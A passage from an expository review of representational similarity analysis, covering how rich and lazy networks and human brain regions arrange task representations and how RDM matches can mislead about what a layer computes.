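*Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) varied the starting weights in networks that learned task A, then task B, then task A again. It cautions that the scale of these weights affects the course of training as well as the dimensionality of the hidden layer. A difference in performance between rich and lazy networks therefore can't be attributed to the arrangement of the stimuli alone.

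### Fitting the arrangement instead of choosing one

A real layer may lie between the three fixed matrices. If a network halves the irrelevant position instead of removing it, the two spots that differ only in y will be 2 apart, halfway between 4 in the grid matrix and 0 in the orthogonal matrix. A regression can fit this only as a mixture of those two matrices.

Flesch and colleagues therefore also built a matrix with adjustable parameters. Four of them set how strongly the layer compresses the relevant and the irrelevant feature in each task. A fifth rotates the points of one task relative to those of the other, and the sixth sets the distance between the two contexts. The fixed matrices are special cases:

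| Matrix | Compression of the irrelevant feature | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | None | 0° |
| Orthogonal | Complete | 0° |
| Parallel | Complete | 90° |

A computer program searches for the parameter values that bring this matrix closest to the measured RDM. The result can depend on where the search begins, so the researchers averaged over 1,000 random starting points.

The rich networks compressed the irrelevant feature far more than the lazy ones did. Rotation was close to zero in both, which means that each feature kept its own direction rather than turning towards a shared scale of output values. Both kinds of network also kept the two contexts apart. Rich and lazy networks therefore differed mainly in compression in this task, which is more specific than finding that one matrix fits better than another.

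### Trees in the scanner

For the human version of the experiment, Flesch and colleagues replaced the spots with drawings of trees that had five levels of leaf density and five levels of branch density. A coloured frame showed which of two gardens the tree was for. Whether a tree would grow depended on leaf density in one garden and branch density in the other. Participants had to discover this by trial and error as they decided whether to plant each tree. They practised the gardens in separate blocks the day before the scan. The brain analysis included 31 people.

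The regression for the brain data used seven matrices. Besides the grid, orthogonal and parallel matrices, it included a rotated grid, a matrix for branch density alone, one for leaf density alone, and a diagonal matrix that combined the two densities into a single scale used in both gardens.

The orthogonal matrix fitted best in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the posterior parietal cortex and the mid-cingulate cortex. In early visual cortex, the matrix for branch density alone fitted best. The adjustable matrix gave similar results for the other three regions, with strong compression of the irrelevant feature and no reliable rotation.

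As a separate check, the team trained a linear classifier to tell high from low values of a feature in the garden where that feature mattered, then tested it in the other garden. It succeeded reliably only in early visual cortex. It came fairly close in the prefrontal region, which suggests that the irrelevant feature was weaker there but not absent.

The number of components needed to explain the variance fits the comparison with rich networks less well. If these regions resembled rich networks in every respect, they should have needed few components. To explain 95% of the variance, the prefrontal region needed 15 and the other two needed 19, compared with 9 in early visual cortex. Flesch and colleagues point out that the match with the orthogonal matrix was reliable with only two components. Measurement noise can add many small components to fMRI data, so we may learn little about the task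 from the total count. There is good evidence for an orthogonal arrangement, but much weaker evidence that it accounts for most of what these regions represent.

The parallel arrangement may be absent because the buttons for "plant" and "don't plant" changed sides at random from trial to trial, so a shared scale of planting value could not be used to prepare a particular movement. With fixed buttons, a parallel arrangement might appear in regions more closely involved in controlling movement.

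Participants with a stronger orthogonal pattern also kept the two rules apart better. Their choices followed the two correct category boundaries more closely, with correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.27 to 0.38 across the three regions.

Flesch and colleagues use the starting weights to produce different arrangements in a network, not to model synapses, so their results don't imply that the brain starts with weak connections. The evidence from the brain is also mixed. In their review, Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield describe a study in which monkeys sorted images of animals by two different schemes. In prefrontal cortex, 29% of neurons were active under only one scheme and 2% under both, which resembles the task-specific units in rich networks. But in a memory experiment, the number of dimensions in the neural responses came close to its theoretical maximum, as lazy learning would predict.

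### Two monkeys, two answers

The 2022 study also reanalysed recordings from two monkeys that judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots. The recordings came from the frontal eye fields, a region of the frontal lobe involved in eye movements. Six colours, six kinds of motion and two tasks gave 72 conditions.

The orthogonal matrix fitted best in monkey A, but a matrix for colour alone fitted best in monkey F, whose neurons responded only weakly to motion even when motion determined the correct answer. The orthogonal matrix still had a significant weight in monkey F, so a researcher who tested only that matrix might have reported the same result for both animals. Two animals are too few to tell which is typical.

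The analysis used the period from 300 to 600 milliseconds after the dots appeared, because the tasks were most clearly separated then. Earlier in the trial, the responses were more like a grid, with both colour and motion present. The orthogonal arrangement in monkey A therefore applies to a late stage of the decision, and analysing the whole trial would probably have given a weaker match.

### Learning one task after the other

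The 2022 networks practised both tasks in random order. People can learn tasks one at a time, but standard networks do badly under this blocked training, because learning the second task overwrites the first. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023) found that a standard network's hidden layer had an orthogonal arrangement after mixed, or interleaved, training on the spot task. After blocked training, the network applied the second rule to both tasks and no longer distinguished between them. The paper calls this second arrangement "parallel", but a matrix for y alone describes it better than the parallel matrix above, because the layer represented y in both tasks.

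In an earlier experiment with the trees, people did the opposite, performing better after blocked than interleaved training. To reproduce this, the team made two changes to the network.

The first makes the task cue "sluggish", so that some of the previous cue carries over to the next trial:

cue received = (1 − α) × current cue + α × cue received on the previous trial

If α is 0.8 and the task switches to B after a long run of A, the cue for B has a strength of only 0.2 on the first trial, while the cue for A is still at 0.8. After ten trials of B, its cue has risen to 0.89, so the cue is clear for almost all of a long block. When the tasks alternate at random, both cues fluctuate around one half and give the network little information about which task is active.

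The second change alternates ordinary training with a Hebbian learning step, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. Over time, this step gives each hidden unit cue weights of opposite signs for the two tasks, so that different units switch off in each task. Training on task B then leaves most of the units used for task A unchanged.

The combined network, like the human participants, did better after blocked training. To see why, Flesch and colleagues fitted the grid, orthogonal and diagonal matrices to its hidden layer. After blocked training the orthogonal matrix fitted best, and 41.3% of the units were selective for the relevant feature of one task. After interleaved training the diagonal matrix fitted best, and 99.4% of the units did not distinguish between the tasks.

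The diagonal matrix arranges the stimuli by x + y. A spot at (2, 2) has a high total and requires a high output in both tasks, so a network that ignores the cue will get it right. A spot at (2, −2) has a total of 0, but the correct output is high in task A and low in task B. The network uses the same representation for both tasks, so it makes errors wherever their correct outputs differ. People trained on mixed trials made more errors of this kind than people trained in blocks.

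The diagonal arrangement is still only a prediction for the brain, because the people scanned in 2022 had all practised in blocks. Even with the Hebbian step, the network forgot more as the blocks grew longer, and the researchers had to balance the two kinds of learning carefully. The general form of the step worked because the cue was the largest source of variation in the input. This was no longer true with the tree images, so the researchers had to restrict the step to the connections from the cue. They tested only two tasks.

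### When the two tasks have the same structure

The two rules in the spot and tree tasks had nothing in common. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025) expected a shared representation to help when the rules are alike, but they found the reverse.

The 54 participants predicted whether a seed would grow. For one kind of seed, growth depended on the amounts of sun and water, and the seed grew when the two were roughly equal. For the other kind, growth depended on the horizontal and vertical position of a dot. One group had the same rule for both kinds. For the other group, the rule for position was reversed, so the seed grew when one value was high and the other correspondingly low. The two kinds appeared in random order during training. The same-rule group was right on 60% of training trials and the different-rule group on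 67%. In a later test without feedback, the groups no longer differed significantly.

The researchers recorded brain activity with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from moment to moment. They built a matrix across the two tasks by treating sun and water as positions on the screen, so a stimulus from one task was close to a stimulus from the other if their pairs of values were similar. During training, this matrix correlated positively with brain activity in the same-rule group, so the tasks seemed to share a representation. In the test, the correlation was negative in both groups.

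Menghi and colleagues interpret the change as a sign that the brain had moved the tasks into separate representations, but the negative correlation doesn't quite show this. They measured neural distances as correlation distances. If the two tasks used unrelated directions, those distances should be about the same for every cross-task pair, and the correlation should be near zero. A negative correlation means that stimuli with similar values produced especially different patterns, which is closer to two scales running in opposite directions than to two perpendicular ones. Either arrangement could reduce confusion between the tasks, but only the perpendicular one would match the orthogonal matrix.

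The team also trained networks with one hidden layer on similar tasks and varied how much the inputs for the two tasks overlapped. When the inputs were unrelated, it made no difference whether the rules were the same. When they partly overlapped, networks with different rules learned faster, as the human participants had. When the inputs were identical, networks with the same rule learned much faster, because they could ignore the cue and treat both tasks as one. Menghi and colleagues explain the result for partly overlapping inputs by saying that tasks with the same structure take longer to separate. This is plausible, but their evidence from the networks is mainly learning speed rather than a comparison of the networks' RDMs during training.

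In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) had people and networks learn task A, then task B, and then return to task A. When the tasks were similar, both groups learned task B faster (transfer) but made more errors when they returned to task A (interference). In the networks, this happened because training on task B reused the representations from task A and overwrote part of them. Some people, whom the researchers call "lumpers", showed more transfer and more interference than others.

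Menghi and colleagues suggest that the order of training explains the disagreement, since they mixed the tasks and Holton and colleagues did not. A learner who has finished task A can build on it, but one who learns both tasks at once must keep them apart from the start. The network results from Menghi and colleagues suggest that the overlap between the inputs also matters, but no experiment has yet varied both overlap and training order.

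### Do meaningful labels separate tasks?

Habibi, Verbeke and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Anchors Facilitate Task Encoding in Continual Learning*, asked whether people keep tasks apart more easily when the tasks have familiar meanings. Participants learned to classify eight drawings of insects in three tasks, one based on the legs, one on the antennae and one on the jaws. Some people chose between meaningful answers, such as "warm" or "cold" in one task and "urban" or "rural" in another. Others answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether the insect could live on a planet of a certain colour.

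People with meaningful labels stayed accurate when the tasks were later mixed, while accuracy fell in the other group. In another experiment, with 213 people, the comparison group chose between arbitrary shapes, such as a triangle and a star. People with meaningful labels were more accurate overall, but the drop in accuracy from training to test did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.10). That experiment is better evidence that meaningful labels help in general than that they protect against forgetting.

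To look for differences in representation, the researchers trained recurrent networks, which process each trial over several time steps, to reproduce participants' responses. They calculated two scores from the hidden layer. Task separation was the average distance between the patterns for the same insect in different tasks. Task specialization was the correlation between the layer's RDM within each task and the matrix that a correct solution implies. Task separation is related to the context distance in the adjustable matrix, and task specialization depends on how much the layer suppresses irrelevant features.

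In the first experiment, networks fitted to people with meaningful labels had higher task separation (p = 0.03), but specialization did not differ. Neither score differed between the groups in the two later experiments that included this analysis. The evidence that meaningful labels increase task separation is therefore weak, and Habibi and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

Both scores predicted how accurately people learned the tasks in all three experiments. However, the networks learned from the same responses that determined accuracy. A participant who ignores the cue will tend to give an insect the same answer in every task, and a network can learn those answers without separating the tasks. The scores may therefore measure how well a person distinguished the tasks rather than how the person's brain represented them.

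## Do task variables replace stimulus features from layer to layer?

Flesch and colleagues analysed networks with a single hidden layer on the spot task, so their results can't show how an arrangement changes with depth. A deeper network might represent the whole picture in its early layers, lose the irrelevant feature in the middle ones, and represent little besides the answer near the output. Task variables would then replace stimulus features, much as category structure grows with depth in networks trained on labels.

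### What a test across layers needs

The test needs at least three matrices, one each for the stimulus, the context and the response. It also needs more than the four conditions in the example of the cat and the rope under the cues "alive" and "long". For each of the six pairs of conditions in that example, the three distances add up to 2, so any two of the matrices determine the third, and a regression cannot estimate a separate weight for each.

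More pictures solve the problem. Suppose we use eight pictures, two for each combination of alive or not and long or not, and the network processes each one under both cues. That makes 16 rows and 120 pairs of rows. The strongest correlation between any two of the matrices is now −0.25, and a regression can fit all three together.

The design works only if the same stimulus calls for different responses. *Neural representations for multi-context visuomotor adaptation* (2023) tested 22 people who used a mouse to move a cursor in directions shown on a screen. With an ordinary mouse, the direction on the screen and the direction of the hand would always agree. In the study, the cursor's movement was rotated 90° clockwise, rotated 90° counterclockwise, or mirrored, so the same direction on the screen needed a different hand movement in each context. Classifiers could identify the direction on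 the screen from activity in visual cortex, and the direction of the hand from activity in many regions, including primary motor cortex.

The researcher has to run the regression in every layer of the network and repeat it in untrained copies, because random weights also pass information about the picture and the cue to later layers. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (2016) found that architecture alone made a network somewhat similar to the brain, but that the layers matched the order of brain regions only after training.

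A good fit with the response matrix is also expected in the last layer, because a network that performs the task must separate the answers there. A more informative test is how early the response matrix begins to fit, and whether the irrelevant feature has lost its influence by that layer. The spot task would suit this test if the networks had more layers.

### A missing object in Qwen2-VL

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested two hypothesis matrices in every layer of Qwen2-VL, a model that takes pictures and text as input and produces text. The model divides its input into tokens, each representing a small square of the picture, a word or part of a word, and keeps a list of activations for each token. Each layer updates these lists, partly through attention heads, which copy information between tokens.

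The model received a picture of several coloured shapes and an unfinished sentence that named all but one of them, such as "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a". It had to complete the sentence with the remaining shape, for example "green triangle".

Each row of the matrices stood for one trial. In the position matrix, the distance between two trials was the distance between the object's places in the two pictures, divided by the largest possible distance. The feature matrix was the average of a zero-one matrix for colour and another for shape. (The researchers used similarities instead of distances, which doesn't change the correlations.) On a grid of two by two objects, three pairs of trials would have these distances:

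| Missing object in the two trials | Position matrix | Feature matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Red square top left, red square bottom right | 1 | 0 |
| Red square top left, red circle top left | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red square top left, blue circle top right | 0.71 | 1 |

The team correlated each matrix with the layers separately. Every object was the missing one equally often in every position, so the two matrices are almost uncorrelated, and testing them separately is less of a problem than usual.

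At the comma after each object named in the sentence, the position of that object best fitted the activations in layers 14 to 17. At the last token, just before the answer, the position of the missing object fitted best in layers 18 to 21, and its colour and shape in layers 23 to 26. Assouel and colleagues infer that the model first locates the named objects, then works out the position of the missing one, and finally looks up the colour and shape at that position.

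At the last token, then, features follow position across the layers rather than being replaced by it. But the colour and shape of the missing object are also the answer, so the feature matrix is also a response matrix, and the test can't separate the colour in the picture from the colour word the model is about to produce. Position is closer to a task variable here, because the sentence determines which position matters.

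The feature matrix also overlaps with the wording of the sentence. Every picture contained the full set of objects, so two trials with the same missing object had sentences that named the same other objects. A layer that only pooled the words of the sentence would therefore partly match the feature matrix. This may explain why *Reproduction of "Visual symbolic mechanisms"* (2026), an independent attempt to repeat the study, found the same order of peaks but also found that the feature matrix fitted the first layers at the last token. Testing an untrained copy of the model could show how much of the match comes from wording, but Assouel and colleagues report no such baseline.

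### Moving the position inside the model

The team copied activations from one run of the model into another to test whether the model uses position to find its answer, since a match with the position matrix doesn't show this. For example, one picture might have an orange triangle on the left and a purple one on the right, with a sentence that names the orange one. The correct answer is "purple". In a second picture the triangles are swapped, so the purple one is on the left, but the answer is still "purple".

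The researchers copied an attention head's output at the last token from the second run into the first. If the head carries the colour of the missing object, the model's answer should stay the same, because that object is purple in both pictures. If the head carries the object's position, the model should take the colour from the left of the first picture and wrongly answer "orange".

The heads with this effect were mainly in layers 18 and 19, where the position matrix also fitted well. Copying at the named object's tokens revealed first-stage heads in layers 12 to 16. To find the heads that retrieve features, the team changed the missing object's colour but not its position. Those heads were mainly in layers 20 to 27.

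In computer-generated scenes with two coloured animals, the team then changed the position directly by averaging the relevant activations for each of the two positions, subtracting one average and adding the other. All seven models tested gave the predicted answer more than 79% of the time for the heads of each of the three stages. These figures may be somewhat high, because the researchers reported results for the number of heads and the strength of change that worked best.

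In the original study, the interventions therefore confirm the order of the stages, but the reproduction only partly supports their results. The heads for the three stages followed the expected order in most models. Several interventions worked less well in the LLaVA models, and removing the supposedly important heads harmed counting only slightly more than removing unimportant ones. The reproduction used one example per condition to find the heads, compared with 50 in the original. This may explain some of the failures, but using 36 examples for one LLaVA model didn't improve its results.

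### What the last token leaves out

In the first version of the paper, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) also report how well the feature matrix fitted at the tokens for the named objects. At those tokens, colour and shape fitted best in early layers and position fitted best in the middle layers. Combined with the results at the last token, this gives a sequence from features to position and back to features.

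*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar sequence in models that process only text. Early layers turn words into abstract variables based on the relations between the words, and intermediate layers continue the pattern using those variables. According to Assouel and colleagues, the models eventually turn the variables back into words.

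Information that fades from one token may remain at others. In the first version, the team swapped two objects' position information at the picture's tokens in layers 21 to 28, and Qwen2-VL then reported the colour of the wrong object in 93% to 99% of cases. In those layers, features have largely replaced position at the last token, but the picture's tokens still carry position. They must also carry colour and shape, because the model retrieves them from there. The reproduction did not get similar results with a later form of this swap, so the percentages are uncertain. Even so, the order of peaks at one token can't establish that a whole layer has replaced one kind of information with another.

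*Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports a change in the visual part of a model, a vision transformer trained to take a question along with the picture. The middle layer grouped scenes by whether they contained the thing mentioned in the question. A later layer divided these groups further by object, and the final layer regrouped the scenes by answer. RSA and copied activations both supported this order. The question determines which answer a scene requires, so this design is closer to task switching than the missing-object test is. Still, the middle layer and the later one are more informative than the final layer, where grouping by answer is expected.

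### From visual to motor cortex

In *Multitask representations in the human cortex transform along a sensory-to-motor hierarchy*, Ito and Murray (2022) used fMRI data from 24 people who performed 26 tasks, ranging from arithmetic to watching films, with 45 conditions in total. For each of 360 regions of cortex, they built a table of how similar the activation patterns were between every pair of conditions.

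They compared these tables with one another, not with hypothesis matrices, and measured the dimensionality of each as

D = (Σ λₖ)² / Σ λₖ²

where the λₖ are the table's eigenvalues, which give the sizes of its independent components. Three components of equal size give a dimensionality of 3. If one has size 10 and the other two have size 1, the dimensionality is only 1.4.

The tables varied most along a line from sensory regions through association regions, which combine information from different sources, to motor regions. Dimensionality fell from sensory to association cortex and rose again towards motor cortex. Ito and Murray point out that in networks trained to recognise images, dimensionality typically rises first and then falls.

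To investigate what produces the brain's profile, they trained networks with ten hidden layers to predict activity at 276 points in a motor region of the cortex from activity at 81 points in a visual region. Each input came from one of the 45 conditions. The networks did not perform the tasks themselves.

The researchers varied the size of the starting weights. With small weights, which lead to rich learning, dimensionality fell and then rose across the layers, as in the brain. Large weights, which lead to lazy learning, did not produce this pattern.

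The two regimes also differed in how the motor arrangement replaced the visual one. Ito and Murray compared every layer's table with those of the visual and motor regions. In rich networks, the match with the visual region fell first, and the match with the motor region then grew. In lazy networks, the visual arrangement persisted through the hidden layers, and almost all of the change took place in the final set of weights. Adding layers is therefore not enough to produce a gradual replacement, since networks with the same ten layers and the same data can also make the change nearly all at once.

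The rich networks were also more similar to the brain overall. The average cosine similarity between their tables and those of the brain regions was 0.42, compared with 0.37 for the lazy networks. The difference is modest, and the lazy networks were more similar to the regions nearest the sensory end, which were mostly visual.

The tasks used different materials, so two conditions could differ in what people saw, what they had to do, or both. The visual and motor tables therefore shouldn't be read as stimulus and response matrices. Ito and Murray acknowledge that the tasks do not combine their components systematically. Eleven of the 26 tasks required no response, so the motor table can't reflect only which button people pressed. The networks were also linear, so a task could not switch a unit off, although it did in the rich networks trained on the spot task. The lazy networks still provide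 something close to an untrained baseline, because their hidden layers change little during training.

Different variables can also appear one after another within a single brain region. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (2025) found both stimulus and response information in the lateral prefrontal cortex of monkeys. Classifiers trained on related tasks detected the colour category of the stimulus first and the direction of the response 63 milliseconds later. fMRI is too slow to separate the two.

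### Networks with more than one visual task

A vision network can also learn two tasks without a cue, by using a separate set of outputs for each. The same picture then produces the same activations in the shared layers for both tasks, so researchers can't use a context matrix to detect an effect of task there. They can instead ask at which layer the features for one task separate from those for the other.

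*A tale of two lexica* describes an experiment in which Dobs and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture, one to categorise faces and the other to categorise objects. Each network did worse than the other on the task it had not learned. The tasks seem to need different features, but comparing separate networks can't show at which layer a shared network would divide.

Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, trained networks on combinations of four tasks: identifying faces, detecting faces, categorising objects and detecting objects. They used RSA to compare the networks with people's behavioural and brain responses to images of objects that seem to have a face. Networks whose training included categorising objects represented these images differently from the others. Adding a task can therefore change how a network arranges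 stimuli, but the study doesn't show where in the network processing for the different tasks diverges.

*Predictive processing as a scalable computational principle for embodied multitask intelligence* (2026) tested whether the modules of a robot-control network play different roles. It removed each module's contribution in turn and measured the effect on the network's predictions of what the robot would see. The visual module contributed continuously, while the executive module's contribution changed mainly at the boundaries between subtasks, such as the start of a reach. This resembles a progression from stimulus to task, but the designers had already given the modules different places in the network. The measure also covers only visual predictions, so it can't show how much each module represents the robot's movements.

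Learning one task doesn't necessarily remove information that only another task needs. *Challenging the Classical View* (2023) reports that networks trained to identify people also come to represent facial expressions, and that networks trained on expressions come to represent identity. It also cites evidence that the late layers of identity networks retain head direction. An identity network should give the same answer for any expression or head direction, so a strict replacement of stimulus features would have removed both. Expression and head direction may still have little effect on the distances in those layers. Fitting matrices for identity, expression and head direction together at each layer would show how large that effect is.

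## When does a matrix mislead about what a layer computes?

A matrix can show how much a property shapes a layer's distances, but not how much the network's output depends on it. A network can compute a variable even if that variable's matrix hardly fits any of the network's layers. A matrix can also fit two systems equally well although they process the pictures differently.

### Easy features that hide hard ones

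Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained small networks on lists of 32 binary digits. Half of each list carried an easy feature, which a single layer of weights can extract, and the other half carried a hard feature, which requires at least one hidden layer. For some networks the easy feature determined the correct label, for others only the hard feature helped to predict it, and a third group had to report both features. In the last hidden layer, the RDMs of the networks that reported both features closely resembled those of the networks trained on the easy feature. A researcher who saw only that comparison would probably not suspect that the networks reporting both features had learned the hard one.

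In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) measured how much of a layer's variation each feature explains. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the number of ones among four other inputs was odd. The networks classified both perfectly on lists of inputs that weren't in the training data, but the easy feature explained far more of the variation. In a follow-up paper by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in the last layer before the output, and the hard feature explained about 5%. The output layer uses the two features in the same way, for one yes-or-no classification each, so the difference doesn't reflect their importance to the task.

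An invented example shows how such shares affect a layer's correlation with a hypothesis matrix. Suppose the easy feature is whether the background is dark, and the hard feature is whether the picture shows an animal. The two features are independent, and each splits the pictures in half. Background accounts for 50% of the layer's variance and animacy for 5%, each in its own direction, and the remaining 45% is spread evenly over 100 other directions. If the total variance is 1, a difference in background adds 2.0 to the squared distance between two pictures, and a difference in animacy adds 0.2. For a large set of pictures, the squared distances correlate at 0.99 with the background matrix and at 0.10 with the animacy matrix.

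Animacy has a tenth of background's variance in the activations but only a hundredth of its variance in the squared distances, because variance depends on the square of the differences. The category matrix therefore explains 1% of the variance in this layer's distances, although the network's answers to one of its two questions depend entirely on animacy. A task matrix would also explain little of the variance if the response were the hard feature and some visible property of the stimulus were the easy one.

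Joint regression can correct this, but only if the researcher knows that background matters and includes it. With both matrices in the regression, the weights are 2.0 and 0.2, and the partial correlation for animacy, controlling for background, is 0.62. Without the background matrix, the score for animacy stays at 0.10, which is easy to dismiss.

### Where the bias comes from

Part of the explanation is that networks usually learn easy features first, and the features they learn first tend to take up more of the variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature before introducing the easy one, the gap in variance narrowed but did not close.

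How common a feature is in the training data also affects how much variance it explains. A feature present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them. In transformers trained to answer questions about sentences, features with many possible answers, such as which noun is the subject, explained more variance near the output than features with only two, such as singular or plural. A binary distinction like animacy could therefore explain less variance than a task with many possible responses, even if the network learns both equally well.

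The 2024 paper also found that the easy feature's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was improving on the hard feature. A rising match with a feature's matrix therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network is still learning that feature, just as the falling match with number in the dot experiment didn't mean that the network was losing it.

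The bias varies between networks, so researchers can't remove it with a standard correction. ResNets trained to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object represented shape most strongly, although they learned colour fastest. Some small networks trained with both the Adam optimiser and dropout, which switches off random units during training, ended up with a slight bias towards the hard feature. In networks that compared objects within a picture, the biases were very weak by the last layer before the output.

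### Two solutions to one problem

A hard feature can also be difficult to find because a network can compute it in several ways. In the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, a network has to answer "yes" only if exactly one of two conditions, X and Y, holds. One hidden layer might have a unit for "at least one holds" and a unit for "both hold", and subtracting the second from the first gives the answer. Another might have a unit for "only X holds" and a unit for "only Y holds", and adding them gives the answer. Lampinen and colleagues use these two decompositions to show why networks that compute the same function can differ internally. The table gives the squared Euclidean distances in each layer, along with a matrix for the correct answer.

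| Pair of inputs | Matrix for the correct answer | Layer with "at least one" and "both" | Layer with "only X" and "only Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither holds, both hold | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Only X holds, only Y holds | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both layers solve the problem perfectly, but each has a correlation of 0 with the matrix for the answer and −1 with the other layer. Real hidden layers have many more units and probably mix several solutions, so their correlations should be less extreme.

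The 2024 study found a similar problem in trained networks. Two networks that had each learned a pair of hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that had learned only easy ones. Researchers sometimes estimate a noise ceiling by treating copies of a network as participants. If the copies compute the same thing in different ways, the ceiling will be low, and some of the variation treated as noise will be part of the computation. In the 2025 paper, networks trained on several easy features matched the networks trained on hard features better than the hard-feature networks matched one another, even though the easy-feature networks could not solve the hard tasks. A hypothesis can therefore reach the ceiling and still omit the features the layer was trained to compute.

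A researcher can write separate matrices for the intermediate steps, such as "at least one" and "both". In the 2024 study, the researchers went further and measured the variance explained by every possible pattern of the inputs behind the hard feature. For networks trained on the hard feature first, this closed the gap in variance explained between the hard and easy features. The method was practical because the researchers knew which few inputs mattered. With photographs, nobody can list all the patterns that might indicate an animal.

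### What weighting and probes recover

Weighted RSA can increase the influence of units that respond to a hard feature, but only if those units respond to little else. According to the 2025 paper, the units that encode the hard feature usually encode the easy one even more strongly. Suppose one unit's activation is e + 0.3h and another's is e − 0.3h, where e and h are the values of the easy and hard features. Weighted RSA allows no negative weights, so the easy feature dominates the distances whatever the weights.

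A linear probe can subtract one unit from the other, which cancels e and leaves 0.6h. Probes can therefore find variables that a matrix misses, as with the 96% read-out of animacy from AlexNet's weakly categorical layer 7. But they also find variables that the network has not learned to compute. Hermann and Lampinen could read an object's colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. After the network was trained on one property, such as shape, probes could still identify the others better than chance, although less accurately than before training.

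Comparing the probe's accuracy on the trained network with its accuracy on an untrained copy helps, because training raised accuracy for the property the network had to report, unless the untrained copy's accuracy was already perfect. The comparison shows what training made easier to read out, but not whether later layers use that information.

### Matches between systems that work differently

The opposite error is to infer too much from a good match. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes a "mimic effect", in which two systems have very similar RDMs even though they transform their inputs differently. The cause is a confound between distances in two different properties of the stimuli, where pairs that are far apart in one property tend to be far apart in the other.

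Their simplest example places birds, bicycles, dogs and airplanes in a plane whose axes are two visual features. For one system, how similar two pictures are depends on the distance between their points. For the other, it depends only on the angle between the points as seen from the origin. Here are some invented coordinates:

| Comparison | Points | Distance | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and bicycle | (1, 4) and (4, 1) | 4.2 | 62° |
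| Dog and airplane | (1, 1) and (4, 4) | 4.2 | 0° |

If the researcher tests only birds and bicycles, both systems separate animals from vehicles, and their RDMs agree. With dogs and airplanes, the distance-based system still separates the two categories, but the angle-based system can't. Dujmović and colleagues call this dependence on the choice of stimuli a "modulation effect". An animate–inanimate matrix would fit both systems on the first set of pictures but only the distance-based system on the second, although neither system has changed.

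The cow mug experiments are a real example of a match that depends on the stimuli. Without the lookalikes, the researchers would probably have found that networks and the human visual cortex both fit the animacy matrix, and might have concluded that the two represent animacy in the same way.

Dujmović and colleagues argue that such confounds are likely in common image collections because the categories form a hierarchy. Whether compared by outline, texture or parts, two dogs usually resemble each other more than a dog resembles a horse, and a dog resembles a horse more than it resembles a hammer. Systems that use different properties can therefore produce much the same pattern of similarities.

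The most direct remedy is to control the stimuli. A later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), calls for experiments that manipulate images to remove the confounds. The sets that pair snakes with ropes and cow mugs with cows do this for shape and animal appearance. But whether experimenters use controlled stimuli or regression, they can separate only the properties they think of.

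*Statistical inference on representational geometries* recommends statistics that allow for variation between stimuli. These would not help with the birds and bicycles, because new ones drawn from the same two clusters would produce the same misleading agreement, however many we added.

In the philosophy of science, *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (Grujičić, 2024) argues more generally that RSA can't establish that a network recognises objects by the mechanism the brain uses, and traces the problem to the variety of similarity measures within RSA. This is a good objection to claims about mechanism, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that a layer's distances follow a certain matrix for a certain set of pictures.

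### Four units on a ring

Networks with the same function can also have different RDMs because of a symmetry in the stimuli. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) starts with a layer that represents a direction, such as where an arrow points. Its four units have preferred directions 90° apart. A unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between the arrow and the unit's preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative.

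Suppose the preferred directions are 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and the four test arrows point in those directions. Each arrow activates one unit fully and the others not at all. If all the preferred directions rotate by 45°, each arrow falls halfway between two units and activates both at 0.71.

| Arrow | Activations, no turn | Activations, 45° turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
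| 90° | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| 180° | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| 270° | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) |

Without the turn, the squared distance between any two arrows is 2, so the RDM doesn't show that the directions form a ring. With the turn, the squared distance is 1 between neighbouring directions, which share an active unit, and 2 between opposite ones. A feature matrix based on the angle between arrows correlates perfectly with this RDM. Without the turn, the correlation is undefined because the distances don't vary. A turn of just 1° would restore the perfect correlation, but neighbours would then be at 1.97 instead of 2, and almost any other influence on the layer would hide the difference.

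A downstream layer can recover any arrow's direction exactly in both cases. Without the turn, subtracting the third unit from the first gives the arrow's horizontal coordinate, and subtracting the fourth from the second gives the vertical one. With the turn, the same method works with different weights. If no direction is special, there is no reason for a network to end up with one set of preferred directions rather than the other.

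More units reduce the effect. As the four-unit layer turns, the cosine similarity between the patterns for two arrows can change by up to 0.5. The maximum change falls to about 0.10 with eight equally broad units and 0.02 with 16. But training can undo this reduction. In some of the researchers' simulations, 15 units gradually lined up in only four directions, which kept turning as training continued. In others, a penalty on activity made all but four units inactive.

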